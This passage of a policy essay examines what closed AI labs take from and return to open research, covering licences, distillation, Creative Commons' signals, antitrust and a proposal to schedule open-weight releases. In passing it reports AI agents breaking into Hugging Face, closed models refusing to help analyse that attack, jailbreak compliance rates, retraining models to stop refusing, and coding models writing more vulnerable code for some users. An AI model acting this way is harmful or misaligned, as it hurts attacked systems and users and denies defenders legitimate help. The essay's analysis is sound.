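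Software is another large part of what they take. In 2020, OpenAI announced that it would standardise on PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks from Facebook, now Meta. Anthropic built its coding product, Claude Code, on Bun, a free program that runs JavaScript. In December 2025 it bought the company behind Bun, so Bun's makers were paid, and it promised to keep the software open source.

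Labs may rely less on shared software in future. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using Claude to help replace other people's software with its own to improve security. If some of that software is open source, Anthropic will take less from open-source developers but will also have less reason to report bugs or contribute fixes.

Closed labs' researchers use open-weight models too, as three recent papers show:

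- In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, looked for patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as flattery. They used a Qwen model and a Llama model.
- In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues, also working with Anthropic, studied how chatbots drift away from their usual helpful character. They used models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.
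- In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared their company's planned open release with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

Anthropic's staff use Qwen even though they can examine Claude's internals. Using public weights lets other researchers repeat an experiment and check the result, which makes the paper more convincing. The developers of Qwen and Llama also benefit by learning about their own models. Google DeepMind needs other companies' weights less because it can publish experiments on Gemma, its own open-weight model.

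### What closed labs give back

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote about 90% of the safety publications that the Future of Life Institute counted. The table gives examples of what else they share, and lists work from the rest of Google under Google DeepMind.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | People's comparisons of chatbot answers; figures on how customers use Claude | HealthBench, a test of medical answers; part of GDPval, a test of office work | Predicted structures of over 200 million proteins |
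| Software | Model Context Protocol, for connecting models to other programs; Petri, for testing models' behaviour | Triton, for programming AI chips; the Codex command-line tool | JAX, for building neural networks; Gemma Scope, for studying Gemma's internals |
| Support for researchers | Free use of models, usually up to $1,000; a four-month research programme | Free use of models, usually up to $1,000; $7.5 million for a British research fund | A research fund, reportedly $5 million to $15 million a year |
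| Early or special access | Pre-release tests by outside groups; fewer safeguards for verified life scientists | Pre-release tests by outside groups | Pre-release tests by outside groups |
| Language-model weights | None | gpt-oss, in two sizes | The Gemma family |

Many of these contributions also benefit the labs that make them. Claude becomes more useful when more programs support the Model Context Protocol, and outside testers find flaws that Anthropic would otherwise have to find itself. Open-weight developers also benefit from their releases, so this is no reason to discount closed labs' contributions.

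Nobody can calculate whether closed labs return as much as they take, because the contributions have no common unit. The Google researchers who published the transformer spent very little compared with the cost of training Gemini, yet their paper was worth far more to other companies than most released models. Measuring contributions by cost would give a very different answer from measuring them by benefit. Much of what labs take also came from universities and volunteers, who benefit little when a lab releases a tool for programming AI chips.

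Google has the best claim to have returned as much as it took from open research. It published the transformer and still releases model weights. In the week of the Fable dispute, it released DiffusionGemma, an experimental model, under the Apache 2.0 licence. But publishing the transformer doesn't show that Google is as generous now, and its DeepMind lab has made it harder to publish papers on generative AI.

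OpenAI helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and has released capable weights, though it keeps its best models closed. Anthropic has the most safety papers on the institute's list but has released no version of Claude. All three labs disclose much less than DeepSeek about how they train their best models. On training methods, closed labs clearly take more than they return, because they can read DeepSeek's papers and use whatever works, while DeepSeek's engineers get no comparable account of Claude or GPT.

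### Does a return have to be in kind?

Tosi's train passenger could not give to charity instead of paying her fare because the railway's rules set what she owed. No such rule requires a lab that studies Qwen to release a model in return. The return only has to be fitting, and it makes sense for each side to give what it can produce most easily. Anthropic has a large safety team and a lot of computing power, so it may help a university more with research and free use of Claude than with weights the university has no hardware to run.

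Free access to Claude is not a full substitute for released weights. If Anthropic publishes an experiment on Claude's internals, outsiders cannot repeat it by sending Claude questions. They need the weights, or at least supervised access to the model's internal calculations. Free access also lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it, and the company's terms ban some of the most natural uses, such as building a competing model. With an open-weight model under a permissive licence, researchers can study the internals, keep using their copy, and build competing models from it.

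In July 2026, closed models refused to help Hugging Face staff analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to the Manhattan Institute. The safeguards probably blocked the requests because analysing an attack can look much like preparing one. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. Safety papers from closed labs could not have replaced it for that work.

A closed lab could have met the need without releasing weights, by approving Hugging Face in advance to use a model with fewer cybersecurity safeguards. This would work for a well-known company that applied before it was attacked, but a small hospital might not think to apply until it was too late. With weights on its own servers, Hugging Face had a model that no other company could switch off. Advance approval would have made its defence depend on closed labs, one of which had built the agents that attacked it.

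Attackers get the same independence. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 American government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The evaluation did not cover GLM-5.2, and open models need not be this compliant when they are released. In the same evaluation, gpt-oss resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model. But anyone who has the weights of any open model can retrain it to stop refusing.

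### Withholding weights because nobody can recall them

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to change or withdraw the model for everyone. Anthropic changed Fable's limit on AI research about a day after launch, and it switched the model off for everyone when the American government intervened later that month. It could not have done either if people had already downloaded the weights.

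Fable's most important protections are classifiers that Anthropic runs separately from the model, so they would not have come with the download. Anyone could run the weights without them, so releasing Fable would amount to releasing Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. A lab that misjudges a model can tighten the safeguards or withdraw it only if the weights have not been released.

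This is a strong reason to withhold the newest and most capable models, but a much weaker one for withholding older models. The UK's AI Security Institute, in figures cited by the Manhattan Institute, found that the best open Chinese models were only 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cybersecurity tasks. An attacker would therefore gain little from the weights of a year-old closed model, because a better open model would usually be available for free. The gap might be different for biology, so a lab would have to check each danger separately.

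Delaying the release of a model's weights also gives the lab time to see how people misuse the model while it can still intervene, though use behind classifiers may not reveal everything the model could do without them. xAI took this approach in August 2025, when it published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Elon Musk described as the company's best model of the previous year.

The other possibility is to release a smaller model made for that purpose, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues trained it to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a skilled attacker might achieve. Even this version did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time. It was slightly better than existing open models at some biology tasks, but the researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not greatly extend what open models could do. The test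 gave OpenAI evidence about harm it could not undo after release, though it could miss methods invented later, and OpenAI was judging its own product.

According to the Manhattan Institute, leading American labs keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. A rival with the weights could use the original, more efficient method of distillation and learn how the lab designed the model. This risk matters less as a model ages, since competitors would rather learn from a newer one. The institute wants labs to release capable models on a schedule after independent safety tests, but admits that few models would be safe enough to publish and good enough to compete with Chinese ones without hurting the labs' business.

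The weights of an old model would be useful to researchers even if the model could not compete with Kimi K3. Anthropic published a well-known study of the internals of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and outsiders could check it properly if they had the weights of that model, which few companies would now want to use. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it would not have to pay to recreate them. It would have to test an old model for dangers and accept that competitors could study its design. Releasing the weights would be a fitting return in kind from a lab that has used Qwen, Llama and Gemma in its own research, and much less risky than releasing Fable.

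## Which criteria separate harmful reuse from acceptable reuse?

People who want AI companies to give more back still disagree about when someone has taken too much. Programmers, lawyers and policy analysts have proposed several tests. Most of these tests were designed for a particular kind of case, so one that suits cloud hosts may give strange results when applied to safety research.

### The proposed tests

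- Did the developer permit the use? Moonshot defended Cursor on this ground when it called the company's use of Kimi K2.5 authorised.
- Was the user honest about who they were and where the work came from? Fedasiuk would have the United States sanction labs for industrial-scale fraud and leave distillation itself alone.
- Did the user give credit? Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation behind a widely used set of licences for sharing creative work, argues in *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) that AI companies should have to. Databricks forbids customers to remove or hide Moonshot's attribution on the Kimi models it hosts.
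- Does the new product replace the original in its market? Buytaert (2019), in *Balancing Makers and Takers to scale and sustain Open Source*, objects to companies that win customers with open-source software they did nothing to maintain.
- Can the user afford to contribute? Both Buytaert and Creative Commons expect less of those with less money.
- Would the practice reduce future releases? Buytaert fears that it would, and Lemley's question about whether producers can still cover their costs is similar. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), which presents a way to detect distillation, suggests that better detection could encourage developers to keep releasing strong models.
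- Does the use raise or lower the risk to other people? Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, recommend asking how much risk openness adds to what closed models and existing technology already make possible.

Cullity's test works from the other direction, by asking what would happen if everyone had to meet demands like the developer's.

American copyright law already uses a version of the market test. ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search tool on 2,243 headnotes, the summaries of legal points that Westlaw publishes with court decisions. A federal appeals court rejected ROSS's claim of fair use, according to Fross Zelnick's *October 2026 FZLZ Minute* (2026). ROSS had used the headnotes to build the same kind of product as Westlaw's, copied more than it needed, and harmed both Westlaw's position in legal research and the potential market for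 licensing headnotes.

The court considered market harm only after finding that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. If Anthropic sued over Claude's answers, it would probably fail at that first step because the answers have no human author. ROSS's tool also produced no new text, so the decision may have little bearing on chatbots.

### Buytaert's makers and takers

Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source program for building websites, and helped build Acquia, a company that depends on it. He calls a company a Maker if it purposely and meaningfully invests in an open-source project. A Taker makes money from the project and has the means to give back but chooses not to. Buytaert does not call Amazon a Maker for offering a project as a service, even though this can add a lot to the project's credibility, because his definition excludes companies whose only contributions are unintentional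 or sporadic.

He imagines a Maker and a Taker that each have $1 million for research and development. The Maker spends $500,000 on the shared project and $500,000 on its own products. The Taker spends $50,000 on the project and $950,000 on its products, 90% more than the Maker spends on its products. To keep up, the Maker has to cut its contribution, which can turn it into a Taker too.

Buytaert does not mind people who use the software for free, since they cost the project nothing and may recommend it to someone who later contributes. But a customer who signs up with one company is unlikely to pay another for the same service, and if a Maker wins that customer, part of the revenue goes back into the project. On this view, Alibaba should welcome a student who runs Qwen on a laptop, but has reason to worry about a hosting company that signs up a business that would otherwise have paid Alibaba.

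He illustrates the problem with a project that two companies could support. The table shows what a company earns.

| The company's choice | The other contributes | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | $50 | $20 |
| Do not contribute | $60 | $10 |

Buytaert's numbers don't describe a prisoner's dilemma, although he calls it one and concludes that neither company will contribute, leaving each with $10. If one company contributes nothing, the other earns $20 by contributing and only $10 by not contributing. The stable result is therefore one Maker and one Taker. The Maker does badly, but it would earn even less if it stopped contributing. For the game to be a prisoner's dilemma, a lone contributor would have to earn less than $10.

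A Taker may leave a Maker much worse off without causing it to stop contributing, which matters for the test about future releases. DeepSeek may be in that Maker's position when hosts undercut its prices.

Buytaert then adds a central body that pays contributors $25 and fines everyone else $25, so each company does better by contributing, whatever the other does. With his numbers, any reward and fine that together exceed $10 would have the same effect.

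Drupal rewards companies that contribute with publicity instead of money. The non-profit Drupal Association records contributions and gives the companies with the most credits more prominence at its conferences and on its website, which had about two million visitors a month in 2019. Buytaert later recommended this approach to other projects, including WordPress, in a post that Werdmuller quotes in *Solving the Maker-Taker problem* (2024). Buytaert admits that tracking and valuing contributions is difficult, expensive and likely to cause conflict.

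A project can also reserve something valuable for its Makers. For example, only Mozilla may use the Firefox trademark. Mozilla earned $542 million from searches in the browser in 2017, which helped pay for Firefox's development. Buytaert notes that all the successful commons Elinor Ostrom studied were closed to outsiders at some point. A developer cannot close off weights it has already released, though it can reserve the right to host them commercially.

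The scheme has other limits when applied to AI. Companies can contribute code to Drupal, but a host has no easy way to improve Kimi K3 itself, so its contribution would probably have to be money, bug reports or better software for running the model. Buytaert also has an interest in the distinction, since his company, Acquia, is Drupal's largest contributor. But he also calls Acquia a Taker of Varnish Cache, an open-source program that it uses heavily and does not help develop. He was Acquia's chief technology officer and did not know whether Varnish needed help. It is hard to say that a company chose not to contribute if nobody there had considered it.

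### Creative Commons' CC signals

Creative Commons designed CC signals for collections of writing, pictures and other data that companies use in AI. Under its June 2025 proposal, a collection's steward, such as a library, would choose one of four signals and specify which uses the signal covers, for example all AI training or only the training of generative models.

| Signal | What the AI developer must do |
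|---|---|
| Credit | Cite the dataset, and link to the collection when an answer draws on it directly, if this is technically possible |
| Credit and direct contribution | Also give money or other support to the steward |
| Credit and ecosystem contribution | Also give money or other support to the wider community that the developer benefits from |
| Credit and open | Also make the AI system open |

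The size of a contribution would depend on how much the developer used the collection and on the developer's "financial means". Simmons also thought that people owe in proportion to what they gain, but he did not take their wealth into account. Creative Commons did not intend the contributions as a price, or even as a reliable way for stewards to recover their costs. The developer would make its own "good faith valuation", so a steward who received very little would find it hard to prove that the developer had broken the terms.

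Many open-weight models would fail the "open" condition. A model could meet it by satisfying the Open Source Initiative's definition or by reaching one of the top two classes of the Model Openness Framework, a scale for how much of a model its developer has released. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its training methods but withheld the training data, and Smith and colleagues note that R1 was rated in the third class. A lab could therefore give away a model worth millions of dollars and still not make the return that the signal requires.

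The original signals relied largely on goodwill. Creative Commons pointed out that websites had long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, and that most complied. It also argued that AI developers should respect creators' wishes because they will need new material, which people may stop sharing if companies ignore those wishes. But this is again a free-rider problem, because each company would benefit if people kept sharing but would save money by leaving the contributions to its competitors.

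*Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports that the people Creative Commons consulted thought "preference signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power". Creative Commons could not solve this by adding a clause to its existing licences, because they cover only copyright and related rights, and in some countries companies may legally train on copyrighted work whatever its licence requires.

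Creative Commons is working on a legally enforceable tool that would let stewards set conditions for access to a whole collection. Companies that copy huge amounts of data might face more conditions, while public-interest uses would be exempt. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the project has "everything to do with locking down content" and nothing to do with open access.

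Creative Commons replies that conditional access is sometimes better than none. Many websites already block all automated visitors, which keeps out archivists and researchers along with AI companies. The tool would therefore make knowledge more open if libraries adopted it instead of blocking everyone, but less open if they would otherwise have shared without conditions.

The project is running late. Creative Commons planned to release an alpha (early test) version in November 2025. That December, *CC Signals* (2025) described trials with Mozilla's dataset-sharing platform and with RSL, a standard for machine-readable licence terms. Creative Commons simplified its plans after experts at a London workshop disagreed about the use of open content in AI, according to *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals*. After a meeting in Chicago in November 2026, it said the alpha version of its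 first legal tool would come in early 2027. It is not yet clear whether AI companies will accept its conditions.

### Newer conditions for model weights

CC signals apply to data, and developers of open-weight models have written their own conditions. Moonshot requires large hosts of Kimi K3 to negotiate an agreement, which is close to what Buytaert wanted in 2019, when he called for licences that welcome free users and discourage companies from taking customers without contributing. BestHub, a website for programmers, attributes a recent move towards stricter licences to Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud selling cheap coding subscriptions based on open models. This explanation is plausible, but BestHub offers no evidence from inside the companies that changed their terms.

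Under the proposed contextual copyleft licence, companies that train models on the licensed code would have to open up those models in return. The proposed text counts access over a network as distribution, according to OpenNET's Russian news item *Копилефт лицензия CCAI, учитывающая применение для обучения AI-моделей*, so a company could not avoid the condition by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling only the model's answers.

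None of these schemes covers safety research, and similar conditions on a paper would do little, since copyright does not cover its ideas.

### Five cases

The table shows how the tests apply to five cases, assuming that the safety method was published without conditions and that the host keeps the required notices and tells customers which model it is running.

| Test | A rival adopts a published safety method | A lab uses the method only to improve its product | Cursor builds on Kimi K2.5 | A host resells a model under the MIT licence | A lab distils Claude through false accounts |
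|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Moonshot | Yes | No |
| Honesty | Yes | Yes | Cursor left out the model's origin at launch | Yes | No |
| Credit | Likely in a paper, less so in a product | Likely in a paper, less so in a product | None at launch | The host names the model | Probably none |
| Replaces the original | Hardly | Perhaps | Partly | Directly | Directly |
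| Can afford to contribute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large cloud companies can | Usually |
| Threat to future releases | Low | Higher if the method's inventor loses sales | Low, since Moonshot later released K3 | Higher if the developer depends on selling access | Closed labs may reveal less |
| Risk to others | Lower | Depends on what the method changes | Little change | Little change | Higher if the copy lacks Claude's safeguards |

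The tests give the most conflicting results for a company that hosts a developer's released model. The host has permission and is honest, but it takes customers from the developer and may be able to afford a contribution. Permission should decide whether the host has wronged the developer, but the loss of customers may still matter to the public if the developer can no longer afford to release models.

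Taking customers cannot be wrong in itself, since a company that trains a better model from scratch does that too. Judging reuse by whether it takes customers is especially misleading for safety research. If a published method makes a rival's model safer, the lab that published it may lose sales to that rival because the method worked.

A company's ability to pay is a better guide to how much it owes than to whether it owes anything. Google does not owe anything for reading a free paper just because it is rich. But once a developer has asked for a contribution, it makes sense to excuse a student and charge a large cloud company.

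The first two cases differ mainly in the lab's purpose. Purpose has little to do with fairness, since both labs used something offered to everyone. It is also an unreliable guide to safety. A lab that cares only about sales may make its model safer because customers want that, and a well-meaning lab may apply the method badly.

Distillation through false accounts does badly on nearly every test, so it doesn't show which one matters most. Suppose a university researcher gave a false name to buy a few thousand of Claude's answers, used them in an experiment and published the results. The researcher would still have lied and broken the terms, but the work wouldn't create a competitor to Claude, and Anthropic would have little reason to change what it releases. Anthropic could reasonably close the account, but government sanctions would be absurd.

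### Unfair use and dangerous use

The last test in the table is about danger, and a dangerous use need not be unfair to the developer. Suppose someone downloads an MIT-licensed model, trains it to stop refusing requests and uses it to write malware. The licence permits the changes, and the developer loses no customers. The user wrongs the people whose computers the malware attacks, and paying the developer would not help them.

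A breach of licence may harm nobody, for example when a company distributes a fine-tuned model and forgets to include the text of the MIT licence.

Giving back can even increase the danger. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and keeps the result private contributes nothing to other developers, but posting the altered weights on Hugging Face would make them available to criminals as well as developers. Removing safeguards isn't always harmful, though. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack on the company's systems, and a security team might retrain an open model so that it doesn't refuse similar work.

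Smith and colleagues recommend a useful comparison between a model and those already available. Removing a model's safeguards adds little risk if people can already download many equally capable models without them, but it could add a great deal if the model is much better at finding security flaws than anything else available.

Ordinary open-source licences cannot make these distinctions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the Open Source Initiative's rules forbid licences from excluding particular fields of use. An approved licence such as MIT or Apache therefore cannot allow medical research while banning work on weapons.

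Some developers write their own restrictions instead. The same paper found that 17.8% of models had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and another 3.4%, Google's Gemma models, came with a separate policy. Such rules are hard to combine with copyleft licences like the GPL, which do not let anyone add restrictions to derived works. A developer may therefore have to choose between a licence that makes companies share their improvements and one that bans dangerous uses.

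Bans are also difficult to enforce once a model has been passed on several times. The open language model BLOOM came with a "responsible AI" licence, a type that can prohibit uses such as surveillance and disinformation. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives weak enforcement as one reason for assessing harm separately from the licence. That seems sensible, because someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence.

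### What can outsiders check?

Credit is the easiest criterion to check, since anyone can look at a product and its documentation. Permission is harder, because a private agreement can replace the public licence, as Moonshot's statement about Cursor suggests. Outsiders can compare prices and products to see whether two companies compete, but they can't tell how many customers would have paid the original developer. A listed company's accounts show whether it could afford to contribute, but a start-up may not publish any.

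It is easier to check whether a developer was honest about its model's origin than whether it was honest when it got access to another model. A leaked model name or a comparison of weights can reveal which model a developer built on. But even a perfect detector of distillation would show only that a model had learned from Claude's answers. To find out whether the developer had lied to get those answers, an investigator would need Anthropic's account records or evidence from inside the developer.

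The effect on future releases is the hardest criterion to establish, because nobody can know what a developer would have released if others had contributed. Developers also have an interest in exaggerating the threat to future releases. Researchers can test what a set of public weights is capable of, but they can't learn from those tests what a particular user is doing with a private copy.

Several of the tests also depend on what people knew or intended. Under Buytaert's test, a Taker must choose not to contribute, and under Creative Commons' test, a contributor must value the collection in good faith. Conduct can be good evidence of intent. A lab that opens thousands of accounts under false names knows it is breaking the terms, and a company that keeps hiding a model's name after a complaint is doing so deliberately. A single omission or a small contribution is much harder to interpret.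 If two people remove the same safeguards from the same model, one to study malware and the other to write it, nobody can tell their purposes apart from the altered weights alone.

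## What reciprocity rules could frontier labs adopt or be held to?

Outsiders can rarely check a lab's motives, so a workable rule must be based on something they can observe, such as a product launch or annual revenue. The table gives one possible version of each of five rules, from least to most demanding.

| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Trigger | How others could check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
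| Name sources | A lab tells customers and the original developer which base model and main published methods it used | Release of a model or product | Comparing public weights, or an auditor reading training records | A page of writing and some lost secrecy |
| Publish safety findings | A lab gives its results to other developers and the public | The end of a study, plus a deadline such as 90 days | An auditor comparing finished studies with publications | Researchers' time and sometimes lost sales |
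| Give access | A lab gives independent and open-model researchers credits and supervised access to internals | An application that meets published criteria | Public figures on applications and refusals | Computing power, staff and security |
| Pay into a fund | Labs and large hosts pay for independent research | Revenue above a threshold | Audited accounts | A fixed share of revenue |
| Release older weights | A lab gives the public a downloadable model | A set age and a passed safety test | Anyone can see whether the file appears | Testing, lost sales and risks nobody can undo |

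### Credit and safety findings

Cursor's page for Composer 2.5 names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point. Adding that line took almost no effort, but naming a Chinese model may be politically risky for a company that depends on one.

A rule that labs must name the methods they used needs a limit, since every language model depends on hundreds of papers. A lab could reasonably name its base model, any other developer's model whose answers it trained on, and the few published methods that made a clear difference in its own tests. Closed labs would object that rivals could use the list to decide what to copy. To address this, a closed lab could show the list of methods to an auditor and publish only the names of the models.

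A duty to publish safety findings needs an exception for details that would help an attacker. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but alarmed cryptographers still formed an emergency review group. The people who maintain a standard need the full details of such an attack before most other people do.

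A lab that used the exception for dangerous results could publish a short notice of what is at risk, give the details to those who can fix the problem, and set a date to reconsider withholding them. Without the notice and the date, a lab could withhold any embarrassing result by calling it dangerous.

Tam writes in *United States* that California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These duties don't include publishing research, but an auditor could also ask a lab for a list of its finished safety studies.

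### Access and money

Outside researchers can use credits to query a closed model, but they need supervised access to study its internals. In a 2024 report, the NTIA, a US government agency, recommended that the government try to secure access to certain closed models for independent researchers.

Amodei has proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements* describes these as outside organisations, such as METR, with continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems, training and safety practices. They would be well placed to check whether a lab keeps its other promises. But they would be few and busy inspecting the lab, so a university group with its own research questions would still need access of its own.

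Giving 1,000 researchers $10,000 each in credits would cost a lab $10 million at list prices, though the computing itself would cost less. But credits are of little use to researchers whose work the lab's terms forbid. Anthropic's limit on Fable 5's help with AI development could have blocked many open-model researchers, so an access programme would have to exempt them from such limits.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest a middle option between access and full release, in which the law would require large labs to release small "analog" models distilled from their biggest closed models and trained in a similar way. Anyone could then study an analog's internals without the lab giving away its best product. However, a flaw in the small model might not exist in the large one, and only people with access to both could check.

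Payments into a research fund would be easier to audit than the access a lab provides. If every AI company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue paid 0.1% of that revenue into the fund, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would owe $20 million a year, nearly three times what OpenAI committed to the British fund in 2026. The fund would need trustees whom the labs do not choose. Contributions would probably also have to be compulsory for the fund to grow large, because a lab could read the research without paying.

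### What the labs already do together

The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research, began with about $10 million, a small sum for companies of this size. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the Forum has revealed very little about how members share information under their 2025 agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether every member contributes information or some mainly receive it.

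The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust worries had made it hard for the members even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes him, adds that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the Forum.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct exchange in 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Each lab gave and received much the same thing, but customers were already using the models, so the tests came too late to affect their release. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the labs may have avoided testing unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

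The closest thing to a successor to the 2025 tests is less formal. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The other two companies did not respond to requests for comment. Such a general statement gives outsiders much less to examine than the 2025 results did.

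### The antitrust obstacle

American law bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat some as illegal "per se", presuming harm without examining the particular case. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

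Felstead thinks joint testing, incident reports and joint work on safety models would probably survive a challenge. Sharing release dates or pricing plans would be riskier, because companies could use this information to compete less.

A joint pause in development is the hardest case under antitrust law because it restricts output. Felstead examines four versions of a pause from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A lab that pauses independently has made no agreement, so it runs little risk. If labs sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat the contract as automatically illegal. If they instead promise a shared auditor that all will pause when any one fails a test, they might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

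Legal uncertainty can discourage even lawful cooperation, because even winning a lawsuit is expensive. Nine days after Amodei's September essay called for a slower pace, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported on a lawsuit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paid subscribers.

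Felstead considers legislation the cleanest remedy. One option is to extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a 1993 law on joint research. Under the act, courts judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages. A company that caused a $10 million loss would owe $10 million instead of the usual $30 million. The act doesn't cover agreements to limit output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.

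Congress could also give labs an antitrust exemption like the one in a 2015 law for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Without Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024. The Justice Department could also invite labs to ask whether it would sue over a particular plan, though it could later reverse its position. Neither new guidelines nor the department's answer would stop private lawsuits.

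A bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026 follows the 2015 model. It lists six kinds of risk, including foreign distillation, help with weapons, and loss of the ability to oversee or shut down AI. Companies could share information about these risks and coordinate delays, but would have to tell the Justice Department before any delay. In court, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk.

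The Just Security article, written by people who helped develop this idea, says these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In early December, Ya Libnan's article reported that no new laws had passed since Amodei's essay.

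People disagree about how much the labs need this protection. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks labs have more room than the debate suggests, and his *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* points to several existing legal routes. Meserole's testimony suggests the members' lawyers are more worried. In any case, antitrust law is a poor excuse for ignoring the rules in the table, because a lab can name its base model, publish a study or give credits to a university without any agreement with its competitors.

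### The Manhattan Institute's exchange

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed offering labs protection from antitrust law so they could cooperate on security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. In return, labs that wanted this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* credits the proposal to Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer.

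The duty would fall only on labs that claimed the protection, so they would know what they owed before accepting it. This avoids asking Anthropic to give something in return for papers that Google published without conditions. The public would give up some protection against collusion in exchange for models that anyone could use. A regulator could also easily check the main obligation, which is to release the weights on time.

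Gupta and his colleagues mainly want an alternative to Chinese models. They argue that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so a company cannot plan a product around the next one. With regular releases, hosts could compete to offer American models at prices close to the cost of computing. Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to more than 45% by April 2026, which suggests businesses value cheap models they can adapt.

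The proposal also cites security tests:

- CrowdStrike found that mentioning subjects such as Tibet made DeepSeek's R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws, even when the subject had nothing to do with the task.
- Booz Allen found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code after learning that the user worked for the American government.
- An American government evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on GPT-5 or Opus 4.

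These are good reasons to want more choice, but they concern particular models and do not prove sabotage. The Manhattan Institute itself says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in a model.

Supporters of open weights also see a safety benefit. The July open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that a few closed models create single points of failure, whereas many people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build protections for it.

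The safety objection is that nobody can recall weights once they are released. A fixed release schedule adds to this risk if a lab loses its antitrust protection whenever a model fails the safety test, because the lab then has a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. If failing has no penalty, a lab that wants to keep its weights private has little reason to make the model safe enough to pass. A regulator could address both problems by accepting a failure but requiring the lab to fix the model or submit a smaller one by a deadline.

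Someone would also have to run the tests. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the White House left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme in August. A piece in Tech Policy Press argues that any government risk review should cover these models, because their ordinary use carries foreseeable risks too. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, Amodei also wants mandatory tests for capable models, open or closed. The Frontier Act, a bill described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), would let the government license independent organisations to assess AI companies. These organisations could test the scheduled releases, provided the labs did not choose their own examiners.

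The Manhattan Institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be both safe and competitive enough, as the choice of release date shows. The best open Chinese models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cybersecurity tasks. If progress is steady, a closed model whose weights were released after 12 months would trail those Chinese models by 5 to 8 months on such tasks. It would add little danger but attract few users who care about cybersecurity skills. A model released after three months might attract them, but it could also give attackers a better model than they already had.

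Removing dangerous knowledge with GRAM could widen the range, but nobody has shown that the method works on a frontier model.

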